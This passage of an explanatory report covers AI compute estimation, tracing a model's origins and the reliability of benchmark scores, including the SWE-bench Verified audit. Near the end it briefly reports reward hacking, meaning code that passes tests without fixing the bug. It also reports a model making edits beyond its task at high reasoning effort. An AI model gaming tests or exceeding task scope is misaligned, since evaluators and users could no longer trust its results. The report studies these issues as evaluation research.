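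Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization range for large runs. Applying that range to MAI-Base-1's chips and useful hours gives between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.6 to 2.7 times the figure calculated from parameters and tokens. This method seems particularly likely to overestimate compute for mixture-of-experts models.

Outsiders can also run the calculation backwards to estimate a number the developer withheld. For its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI disclosed 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and about 5 billion active parameters, but no token count. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 20 to 50 percent, $6ND$ gives between 50 and 126 trillion tokens. This range assumes that pre-training used all the hours, but some probably went to reinforcement learning, so the true number of pre-training tokens could be lower.

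When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. In a study of Chinese models, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its estimates.

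Estimating training compute from benchmark scores assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, which is often false. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored much lower, according to Epoch AI. To reduce the error, Epoch fits the curves relating compute to scores using models of similar efficiency. Distillation would cause another error, since a small model that learned from a large one may score as if it had been trained with far more compute. Researchers also can't use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are themselves based on scores.

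Price is even weaker evidence. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its o1 model when DeepSeek charged about $2.20 for R1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI attributed most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin. So the $10 OpenAI charges per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra is poor evidence of the model's size. It does give a rough upper limit on what the model costs to run, if OpenAI isn't selling at a loss.

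Outsiders can infer a model's size from its speed only if they know how it is run. Chips have to read the active parameters from memory to generate text, so a smaller model is usually faster on the same equipment. But developers can also speed up a model by using more chips, or by adding a component that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) reports that such a component makes Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, two to three times faster with almost no loss of quality. An outsider who judged the model by speed alone could easily think it was less than half its real size.

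Press reports fill some of the remaining gaps. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Epoch labels each estimate with a range that it expects to contain the true value 90 percent of the time:

| Label | Range | An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Within 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
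| Speculative | Within 31 times | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 is in the bottom row. A range that wide is still useful for tracking growth over a decade, but not for ranking two rival models. The uncertainty also matters legally, because California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. MAI-Base-1's pre-training used about a sixteenth of the threshold, so no reasonable error in the count would put it over. For a model with a speculative estimate near the threshold, a regulator would have to ask the company.

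### Why reinforcement learning is harder to estimate

Pre-training has one token count, and every token takes about the same amount of compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text, so the number of tokens depends on how many problems it attempts, how many rollouts it makes for each and how long they are. Developers also discard many rollouts. Microsoft's 16 trial attempts at a problem use compute even if the problem proves too easy, and AI judges add to the total. Chips may sit idle much of the time until the longest rollouts finish or a sandbox finishes running a program, so utilisation estimates from pre-training don't apply.

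DeepSeek's R1 is a rare case in which outsiders made an estimate and the developer later published the answer. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the main RL run from these quantities:

$$8{,}000\ \text{steps} \times 1{,}024\ \text{questions} \times 64\ \text{rollouts} \times 4{,}000\ \text{tokens} \approx 2.1\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

Epoch assumed 8 operations per active parameter for each token, because DeepSeek's attention method needs an unusually large amount of compute to generate text. That gave about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million if the chips were as busy as in pre-training. Epoch took the number of steps and the length of the rollouts from charts in DeepSeek's paper. It took the numbers of questions and rollouts from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the largest source of uncertainty.

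In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek disclosed that it used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason by RL alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is about $294,000, so Epoch's final estimate of $1 million was too high by a factor of more than three.

Epoch may have made a much larger error in the number of rollouts. For a related experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek reports 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts for each, or 512 rollouts per step. Epoch had assumed 65,536. If the main run also used 512, Epoch's count of operations was about 128 times too high, and the chips ran at only about 1 percent of their peak. Epoch had considered even 5 percent unrealistically low. Its overestimates of operations and chip utilization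 would have largely cancelled out, so its cost estimate would be reasonable even though both assumptions were badly wrong.

R1's low reported cost also caused confusion because it covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, the base model. A summary above Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000, but according to the article itself, that was in addition to about $6 million for V3.

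The one other RL figure that *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists is for MiniMax's M1 model, which used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, about 258,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of $0.53 million. The GPU-hours equal 512 chips multiplied by 21 full days, so they show how long the chips were reserved, not how much arithmetic they did.

Microsoft has not published how many days MAI-Thinking-1's RL runs lasted, so readers can work out only how long RL would have needed to match pre-training in chip-hours. The largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, which is about 117,000 chip-hours a day. At that rate, it would have matched the 3.76 million GPU-hours of pre-training after about 32 days, although the RL chips were a newer type, so the hours are not directly comparable.

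### Comparing weights, tokenizers and outputs

Companies also make claims about where a model came from. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "from scratch" and without distillation from third-party models. These are separate claims, because a developer can start from another model's parameters, train on another model's output, or do both. According to Schmid, the database company Chroma did both for its search model Context-1. It started with the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and fine-tuned them on examples it generated with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

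Comparing weights is the best test for inherited parameters, but it requires the weights of both models. The simplest method takes the same block of numbers from each model, $a$ and $b$, and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical blocks. For two unrelated blocks of $n$ random numbers centred on zero, it is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero. One matrix in a DeepSeek-V3 expert has 14.7 million numbers, so chance would typically produce a similarity within about 0.0003 of zero. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so the similarity between a matrix and its fine-tuned copy would be close to 1. If many large matrices in two models have similarities that high, coincidence is not a reasonable explanation.

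The test can give false positives when someone compares the wrong parameters. Some small sets of parameters, such as those that rescale the signal between layers, are positive and of similar size in many models, so they look alike even when the models are unrelated. A shared architecture also proves little. Microsoft AI took the pattern of MAI-Base-1's attention layers from Google's Gemma 3, which it could do by reading Google's report. The test can also miss a copy, because a developer can reorder the units inside a layer without changing the model's output. A careful comparison has to check for such reorderings.

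Tokenizers are easier to compare because many paid interfaces report how many tokens a text used. An outsider can submit unusual words, strings of digits and text in several languages to two models and check whether the counts match. A perfect match on enough difficult examples is good evidence that the models share a tokenizer, but poor evidence that they share parameters.

Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1 uses o200k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. OpenAI publishes this tokenizer, and anyone can use it to train a new model from random parameters. Microsoft AI found that tokenizers it trained itself worked slightly better in some tests, but it kept OpenAI's because its existing tools supported it. An outsider who identified the tokenizer might wrongly conclude that Microsoft had started with an OpenAI model. Similarly, Apertus-70B uses a tokenizer from the French company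 Mistral.

Outputs are the only evidence available for many closed models, and they are the hardest kind to interpret. Researchers can give two models thousands of prompts and compare their phrasing, refusals and mistakes. Odd mistakes that both models make suggest a common origin, especially if no other model makes them. Shared correct answers are weak evidence because good models should agree on them.

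A model's responses may identify it as ChatGPT even if it was not trained on data its developer collected from OpenAI. Interconnects points out that the web now contains so much ChatGPT text that deliberate copying is hard to prove. Two developers may also have bought data from the same supplier, or hired contractors who secretly used the same chatbot. If Microsoft's filters missed some AI-written text, MAI-Thinking-1's responses could resemble those of another company's model even if Microsoft's statement about distillation was true.

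### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2, with a great deal of reinforcement learning inside its own product, but did not pre-train it from scratch. Schmid's March 2026 summary of Cursor's technical report and blog post lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Cursor's documentation is stronger evidence than any comparison of outputs could be, because Cursor knows which model it started with and would gain nothing by falsely crediting Moonshot.

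Without that information, outsiders would have a much harder time tracing the model's origin. Matching token counts could point to the Kimi family, but the MAI case shows why they would not be conclusive. Cursor's training changed all of the model's parameters. Cursor also keeps training the model on user interactions in cycles of about five hours, so it can release several new versions in a day. Anyone comparing outputs would have to find patterns that remained after all this training.

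The base model also changes the compute estimate, because counting only Cursor's own training would leave out most or all of the pre-training. Epoch AI counts the training compute of any pre-trained model that a developer builds on. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens and then developed K2.5 from it. By $6ND$, this adds at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Composer 2's total, almost as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

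### The accusation against DeepSeek

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek's response was published in September, in documents released with the peer-reviewed version of its paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model was trained on the web and would have taken in any AI-written text there.

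Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as any a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But he thought the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method showed that it was probably good enough to work without them.

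This is good evidence against the argument that DeepSeek must have copied OpenAI to get such strong results, but DeepSeek could still have copied examples it didn't need. Its denial covers only reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, so a developer could truthfully say the same after training on ordinary ChatGPT answers. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the referees had to rely on its description. The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out deliberate copying.

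### Why outsiders cannot confirm that a company did not distill

A developer can prove that it distilled a model by publishing the examples and their source, but to prove that it did not, it would have to account for everything the model learned from, and a small omission could matter a great deal. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimated that they averaged 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion in total, which is about 0.04 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. Microsoft AI needed only about a million samples to recover from a collapsed RL run through distillation. An outsider looking for distillation may therefore be looking for a few thousandths of the training text, or less, which later reinforcement learning may have disguised.

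"Distillation" also has no fixed definition. If another company's model only grades the new model's rollouts, the new model learns from those grades without training on any text the other model wrote. OpenAI's terms for customers cover this use too, but a developer who applies "distillation" only to copied text might deny it in good faith.

Even the developer may not know whether a language model wrote some of its training data. Microsoft AI bought some of its data from outside suppliers, whose contractors may have used a language model without saying so. Microsoft can check its own engineers' records, but for bought data it relies partly on suppliers' assurances and imperfect filters. A cryptographic proof that a company trained a model on a particular dataset would not resolve this, because it would not show who or what had written the text.

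## Running the benchmarks again

Anyone who wants to repeat a benchmark score has to know the settings used. Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives a score of 97.0 percent on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 in its abstract. An appendix shows that the model reached that score when it could write up to 256,000 tokens per answer, and 95.0 percent with a limit of 128,000. An outsider who used the lower limit might therefore get 95.0 percent, and both scores would be correct.

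### From question to headline

MAI-Thinking-1's score of 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro depended on more decisions. In each of the benchmark's 731 tasks, the model has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project. Microsoft AI used a simple harness with two tools, a command line and a text editor. The model worked until it stopped using the tools, filled its 256,000-token context or reached 1,000 steps. Hidden unit tests then determined whether it had solved the task.

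For AIME, software extracts the final answer and checks it with an algebra program, with an AI judge (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini) as a fallback. Microsoft AI copied its rivals' scores on the mathematics and science tests from the rivals' model cards, so that comparison mixes several companies' settings.

Anthropic normally ran Claude Opus 5 at the highest reasoning effort and averaged five attempts, but its system card lists exceptions for many benchmarks. The table shows how much a single testing choice can affect a result. The table's figures come from Microsoft AI, Anthropic and, for the public AutomationBench tasks, Moonshot AI's launch post for Kimi K3.

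| What changed | Model and benchmark | Lower score (%) | Higher score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | MAI-Thinking-1, AIME 2025 | 95.0 (128,000) | 97.0 (256,000) |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5, FrontierBench | 25 (low) | 44.4 (extra high) |
| Tools | Claude Opus 5, Chartography | 29.6 (none) | 83.0 (code and image cropping) |
| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierBench | 34.4 (Codex) | 37.5 (mini-SWE-agent) |
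| Rule for three attempts | Claude Opus 5, Toolathlon | 73.1 (all succeed) | 87.0 (at least one succeeds) |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 5, HealthBench | 57.8 (adjusted for length) | 67.1 (unadjusted) |
| Set of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, AutomationBench | 17.0 (private) | 27.2 (public) |

Tools make the largest difference here. Chartography asks about specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. Opus 5 can crop the image and write code to analyse it when it has tools, but otherwise has to read the values directly from the image. The higher score, achieved with tools, is the better guide for people whose software provides them.

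More reasoning usually helps, but on FrontierCode, where models write patches for open-source projects, Opus 5 did best at medium effort, with 53.4 percent. At the highest settings it tended to make edits the task didn't require, which the grader penalised. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, but reported the scores without that instruction. It also ranked each model by its best effort setting, so each score in the ranking is the model's highest of five.

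A score can combine the work of two models. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, safety classifiers intervened in 26 percent of the trials and Opus 4.8 took over. The resulting score of 33.7 percent reflects what a customer would get from the service, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5 itself.

The choice of grader matters most when answers are long. The original judge model for DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, was no longer available, so Anthropic used Opus 4.6 instead. The DRACO paper had found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order of the systems the same. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its scores with the published ones.

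Developers also leave out questions. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program failed too many tests. This seems fair, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's answers. Technical failures are harder to judge. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of 500 SWE-bench problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70 percent of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8 to 71.4 percent.

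### How much a score varies by chance

Even with identical settings, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95 percent of samples, the score will be within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Pro,

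$$\sqrt{\frac{0.528\times0.472}{731}}\approx0.018$$

so the range is about 49 to 56.5 percent. Halving it would take four times as many tasks.

For the 30 questions of AIME 2025,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97\times0.03}{30}}\approx0.031$$

Two standard errors in each direction would give a range of 91 to 103 percent, but a score cannot exceed 100. This simple method works badly for short tests with scores near 100. The Wilson interval, a common correction, gives 84 to 99.5 percent. Microsoft AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.6 percent, less than half a question behind its own model.

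A score of 97.0 percent on AIME's 30 questions works out to 29.1 correct answers, so Microsoft AI must have averaged several attempts. Its appendix gives 16 attempts per question for GPQA Diamond, a science test, but no number for AIME. Microsoft AI can't have used 16 for AIME too, because that would make 480 attempts in total, and 465 correct answers would round to 96.9 percent and 466 to 97.1.

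Averaging removes only the luck of individual attempts. If the model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ and attempts each question $K$ times, then

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right]$$

Suppose a model always solves 28 of the 30 questions and solves each of the other two half the time. Its expected score is 96.7 percent. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points with one attempt per question and 2.4 with 16. More attempts could not bring it below 2.3, because a different set of 30 questions might include more or fewer hard ones.

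Benchmark scores vary between runs and with the choice of tasks, and published error bars may cover only one of these. Anthropic gives Opus 5's score on the Legal Agent Benchmark as 23.58 percent, plus or minus 0.48, from five runs of 1,235 tasks. The 0.48 appears to reflect the variation between runs. The choice of tasks could add a standard error of up to about 1.2 points.

A comparison of two models on the same questions can be much more precise than either score, because a hard question tends to hurt both. Suppose model A solves 386 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and model B solves 366, a gap of 2.7 points. If they had worked on separate samples of 731 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points, and the result could easily be chance. Suppose instead that they worked on the same tasks, and that 40 were solved only by A and 20 only by B. With $b=40$ and $c=20$,

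$$SE_{\mathrm{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{731}\sqrt{60-\frac{400}{731}}\approx0.011$$

The gap is now about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better at such tasks. This calculation requires each model's result on each task, so a reader can't do it from two headline scores.

### Two scores for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the foundation's semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and began deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

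OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The foundation had kept its harness simple so that every company's model would work under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that its models train and run with their reasoning retained, so a test that discards it doesn't reflect how people use them. Each harness suits a different purpose, and the foundation now reports both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games:

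| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness with OpenAI's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting with its memory features on. In the standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into visible notes, which the harness keeps.

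Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent at high effort in July, before the foundation reported a second kind of score, so the fairest comparison is with Astra's 54.8. Comparing it with 99.9 would mean comparing harnesses as well as models.

Other models may have the same problem. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, so a tester who uses one generic harness could underrate K3. But the choice of harness doesn't always matter. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, K3 scored 67.5 percent in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 percent in a simple public one.

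### What independent testers find

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and uses consistent, documented settings for every model. Its overall index combines 59 benchmarks, but Epoch AI says it runs only 13 of them itself, including two old versions of FrontierMath. The rest come from outside leaderboards.

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own measurements and found that most agreed closely. This is good evidence against the suspicion that companies routinely inflate their scores. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test without tools, so evaluators have few settings to choose. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures (how much randomness goes into picking each token) with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the differences were not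 statistically significant with only 198 questions.

Settings matter more when the model works as an agent. Scores also depend on which company serves the model, and Epoch AI found that this caused the widest swings, according to The Decoder. An outsider who rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider may therefore get a different score than its developer did, even if neither made a mistake in the test.

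Anthropic explains in detail why its score for Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and business tasks, differs from the one on the official leaderboard. Anthropic measured 79.9 percent, while the leaderboard lists 76.2. The benchmark's creators made 324 attempts, and in 11 of them their harness produced no record of any work. The leaderboard counts these as failures. Excluding them would raise the leaderboard score to about 78.9, which accounts for most of the gap, and ordinary variation between runs could explain the rest.

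The disagreement over the Legal Agent Benchmark is larger. Harvey, the legal software company that created it, measured Opus 5 at 11.7 percent on tasks it keeps private, about half the 23.6 percent Anthropic measured on the public ones. A task counts as solved only if the work meets every criterion, and the typical task has 56. Opus 5 met about 94 percent of the criteria in both tests. The share of tasks solved therefore depends heavily on whether the missed criteria are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over many, and that may differ between the two sets of tasks. Anthropic also used its own version of the harness, with fewer tools.

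AutomationBench, which tests models on simulated business software, shows a similar gap for several companies' models. Moonshot AI ran Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks and got scores between 27.2 and 29.7 percent. On the private tasks, the same three models scored 17.0 to 18.1 percent, according to the benchmark's own leaderboard. The private tasks may be harder, or the models may have been trained on tasks similar to the public ones.

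Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rates them by comparing their work on tasks with no single right answer. Its GDPval-AA benchmark has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, for which models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. The models can use a command line and browse the web. A judge compares two models' work without knowing which model made which, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess. Anthropic's system card gives ratings of 1861 for Opus 5 and 1736 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5 would win about 67 percent of comparisons between the two.

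Elo ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Earlier in July, Moonshot AI cited Artificial Analysis ratings of 1748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1760 for Fable 5. Anthropic's card lists ratings 12 and 13 points lower, respectively, presumably because new comparisons had come in.

Revising an index can have a larger effect. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, found that many articles had Fable 5.1 leading 66 to 61 on an independent index, based on an outdated version. On the current version, the two models tied at 53. The models are close enough that the choice of tests also determines which one leads. Epoch AI's index put Astra slightly ahead, 166 to 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

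### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models must gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In the first round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent.

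In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

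The 17-point gap suggests that an index can hide differences that matter at work. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Epoch, which graded the work by hand against its own standards. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, and another employer might value different things.

Human graders also score work on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5 for the best agent when the benchmark came out. But the newer models also had a stronger harness, which, according to The Decoder, gave them more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore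 reflects progress in both models and harnesses.

### Success every time

An average score gives little idea of whether a model will succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested the consistency of 18 models with 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times, without tools.

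Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Its ordinary score is 83 percent. If someone picks four of the six attempts at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only

$$\binom{5}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}=\frac{5}{15}\approx33\%$$

The exam's main measure is stricter still, and requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The last column below shows what each model would score if its errors fell at random across all questions and attempts, which is its ordinary score raised to the 16th power.

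| Model | Single attempt (%) | All 16 correct (%) | All 16 if errors were random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column because they tend to fail the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 97.9 percent, almost the same as its single-attempt score, so trying again would rarely help.

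More reasoning made the models more consistent, mainly on text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks. Visual mistakes accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. An image-cropping tool might help with some of the visual mistakes, as it did on Chartography.

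The researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved the original, so "easy" here means that most people can solve it. People answered those questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models did.

The ranking should be treated with some caution because Google wrote the benchmark, ran it and used a Gemini model as the grader. However, Google's models don't come first, and a check with Fable 5.2 flagged only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. The selection of questions may matter more. The researchers kept questions that at least one model on a panel had failed, and the panel eventually had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This may have slightly favoured OpenAI's models, since fewer questions were included because of an OpenAI model's particular weaknesses.

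### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version", which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, rather than the model people could download. LMArena added the released version a few days later, and it came 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the submitted version for human preference, and they changed their policies.

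Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond Meta. They found that a few large companies tested many private versions of their models on LMArena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train models to please its voters.

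Picking the best of many versions inflates the score even when nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena's operators replied that a company that chose to submit fewer versions was not at an unfair disadvantage, and they disputed several of the paper's figures and its simulations. Their reply answers the complaint about unequal treatment better than it answers the statistical complaint. New votes after a model's release gradually correct an inflated score, but only if the company releases the version it tested.

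### What independent testers depend on

Testing has become expensive. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 in total. Few universities could pay that for one model on one benchmark, so testers often need donors, customers or help from the companies they test. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark from Epoch AI and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, after publishing the benchmark. It kept some problems back for its own tests, but readers of the first results didn't know to ask whether OpenAI had access to the others.

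Testers who want to publish on the day of a release also need early access, which only the developer can give. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 included results from ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, so both had evidently tested the model before its release. ARC Prize's result at maximum effort was not ready in time. Relying on this access gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though ARC Prize still published Astra's score of 62.7 percent alongside its score of 99.9 percent.

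Finally, anyone who tests a closed model has to use the company's service, which the company can change. Anthropic warns that effort settings may have changed slightly since it ran MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, so outsiders may not be able to reproduce some of its scores exactly. Safety filters can also lower a score. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of attempts in Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its score on the main measure by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because, by the time they ran the exam, Google had retired the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

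## Whether a high score reflects the ability claimed

Repeating a test can confirm a score without showing how the model got it. The model may have seen the questions in training, practised on tasks that closely resemble them, or found a way to pass the grader's checks without solving the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, has had all three problems. Developers have long quoted scores on it when releasing new models.

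### Leaks, practice and exploits

Contamination often happens by accident. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public repositories, where anyone can read the bug report, the discussion and the fix. AI developers train on such repositories because they contain good code, so the answers enter the training data unless a filter removes them.

Developers commonly train models on tasks like those in a test. Microsoft AI's coding environments, for example, use the same kind of tests as SWE-bench, and its model had the same two tools in training and on SWE-Bench Pro. Few people would call this cheating, since fixing bugs is useful work. But the resulting score is a better guide to well-tested repairs in public projects than to other software work.

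Exploits are reward hacking during the test itself, such as code that passes the unit tests without fixing the bug. The developer may have done nothing wrong, but it misleads readers if it knowingly counts exploits as successes.

A developer who deliberately trains on test questions and presents the score as evidence of ability is cheating. Less blatant cases are harder to judge. A company might pay contractors to write questions in a benchmark's style, have a model reword the real questions, or keep whichever training changes raise the score. Microsoft AI charted its model's results on AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified during reinforcement learning (RL). A developer who uses such charts to make training decisions can gradually fit a model to a test, even if no test question enters the training data.

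Useful knowledge can also be hard to distinguish from a leaked answer. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from later versions of Django, the software it was fixing. An experienced Django programmer might remember it too, but someone fixing the bug at the time could not have, because those versions had not been released.

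### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the audited tasks. Some tests require a detail that the description omits, such as a particular function name, and reject correct solutions without it. Others check for work beyond the task described. In one case, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

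About 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6 percent, and a model that scored 90 percent must have passed at least 32 of them. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. The 83.6 percent limit is approximate, because a model may guess the right function name, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws.

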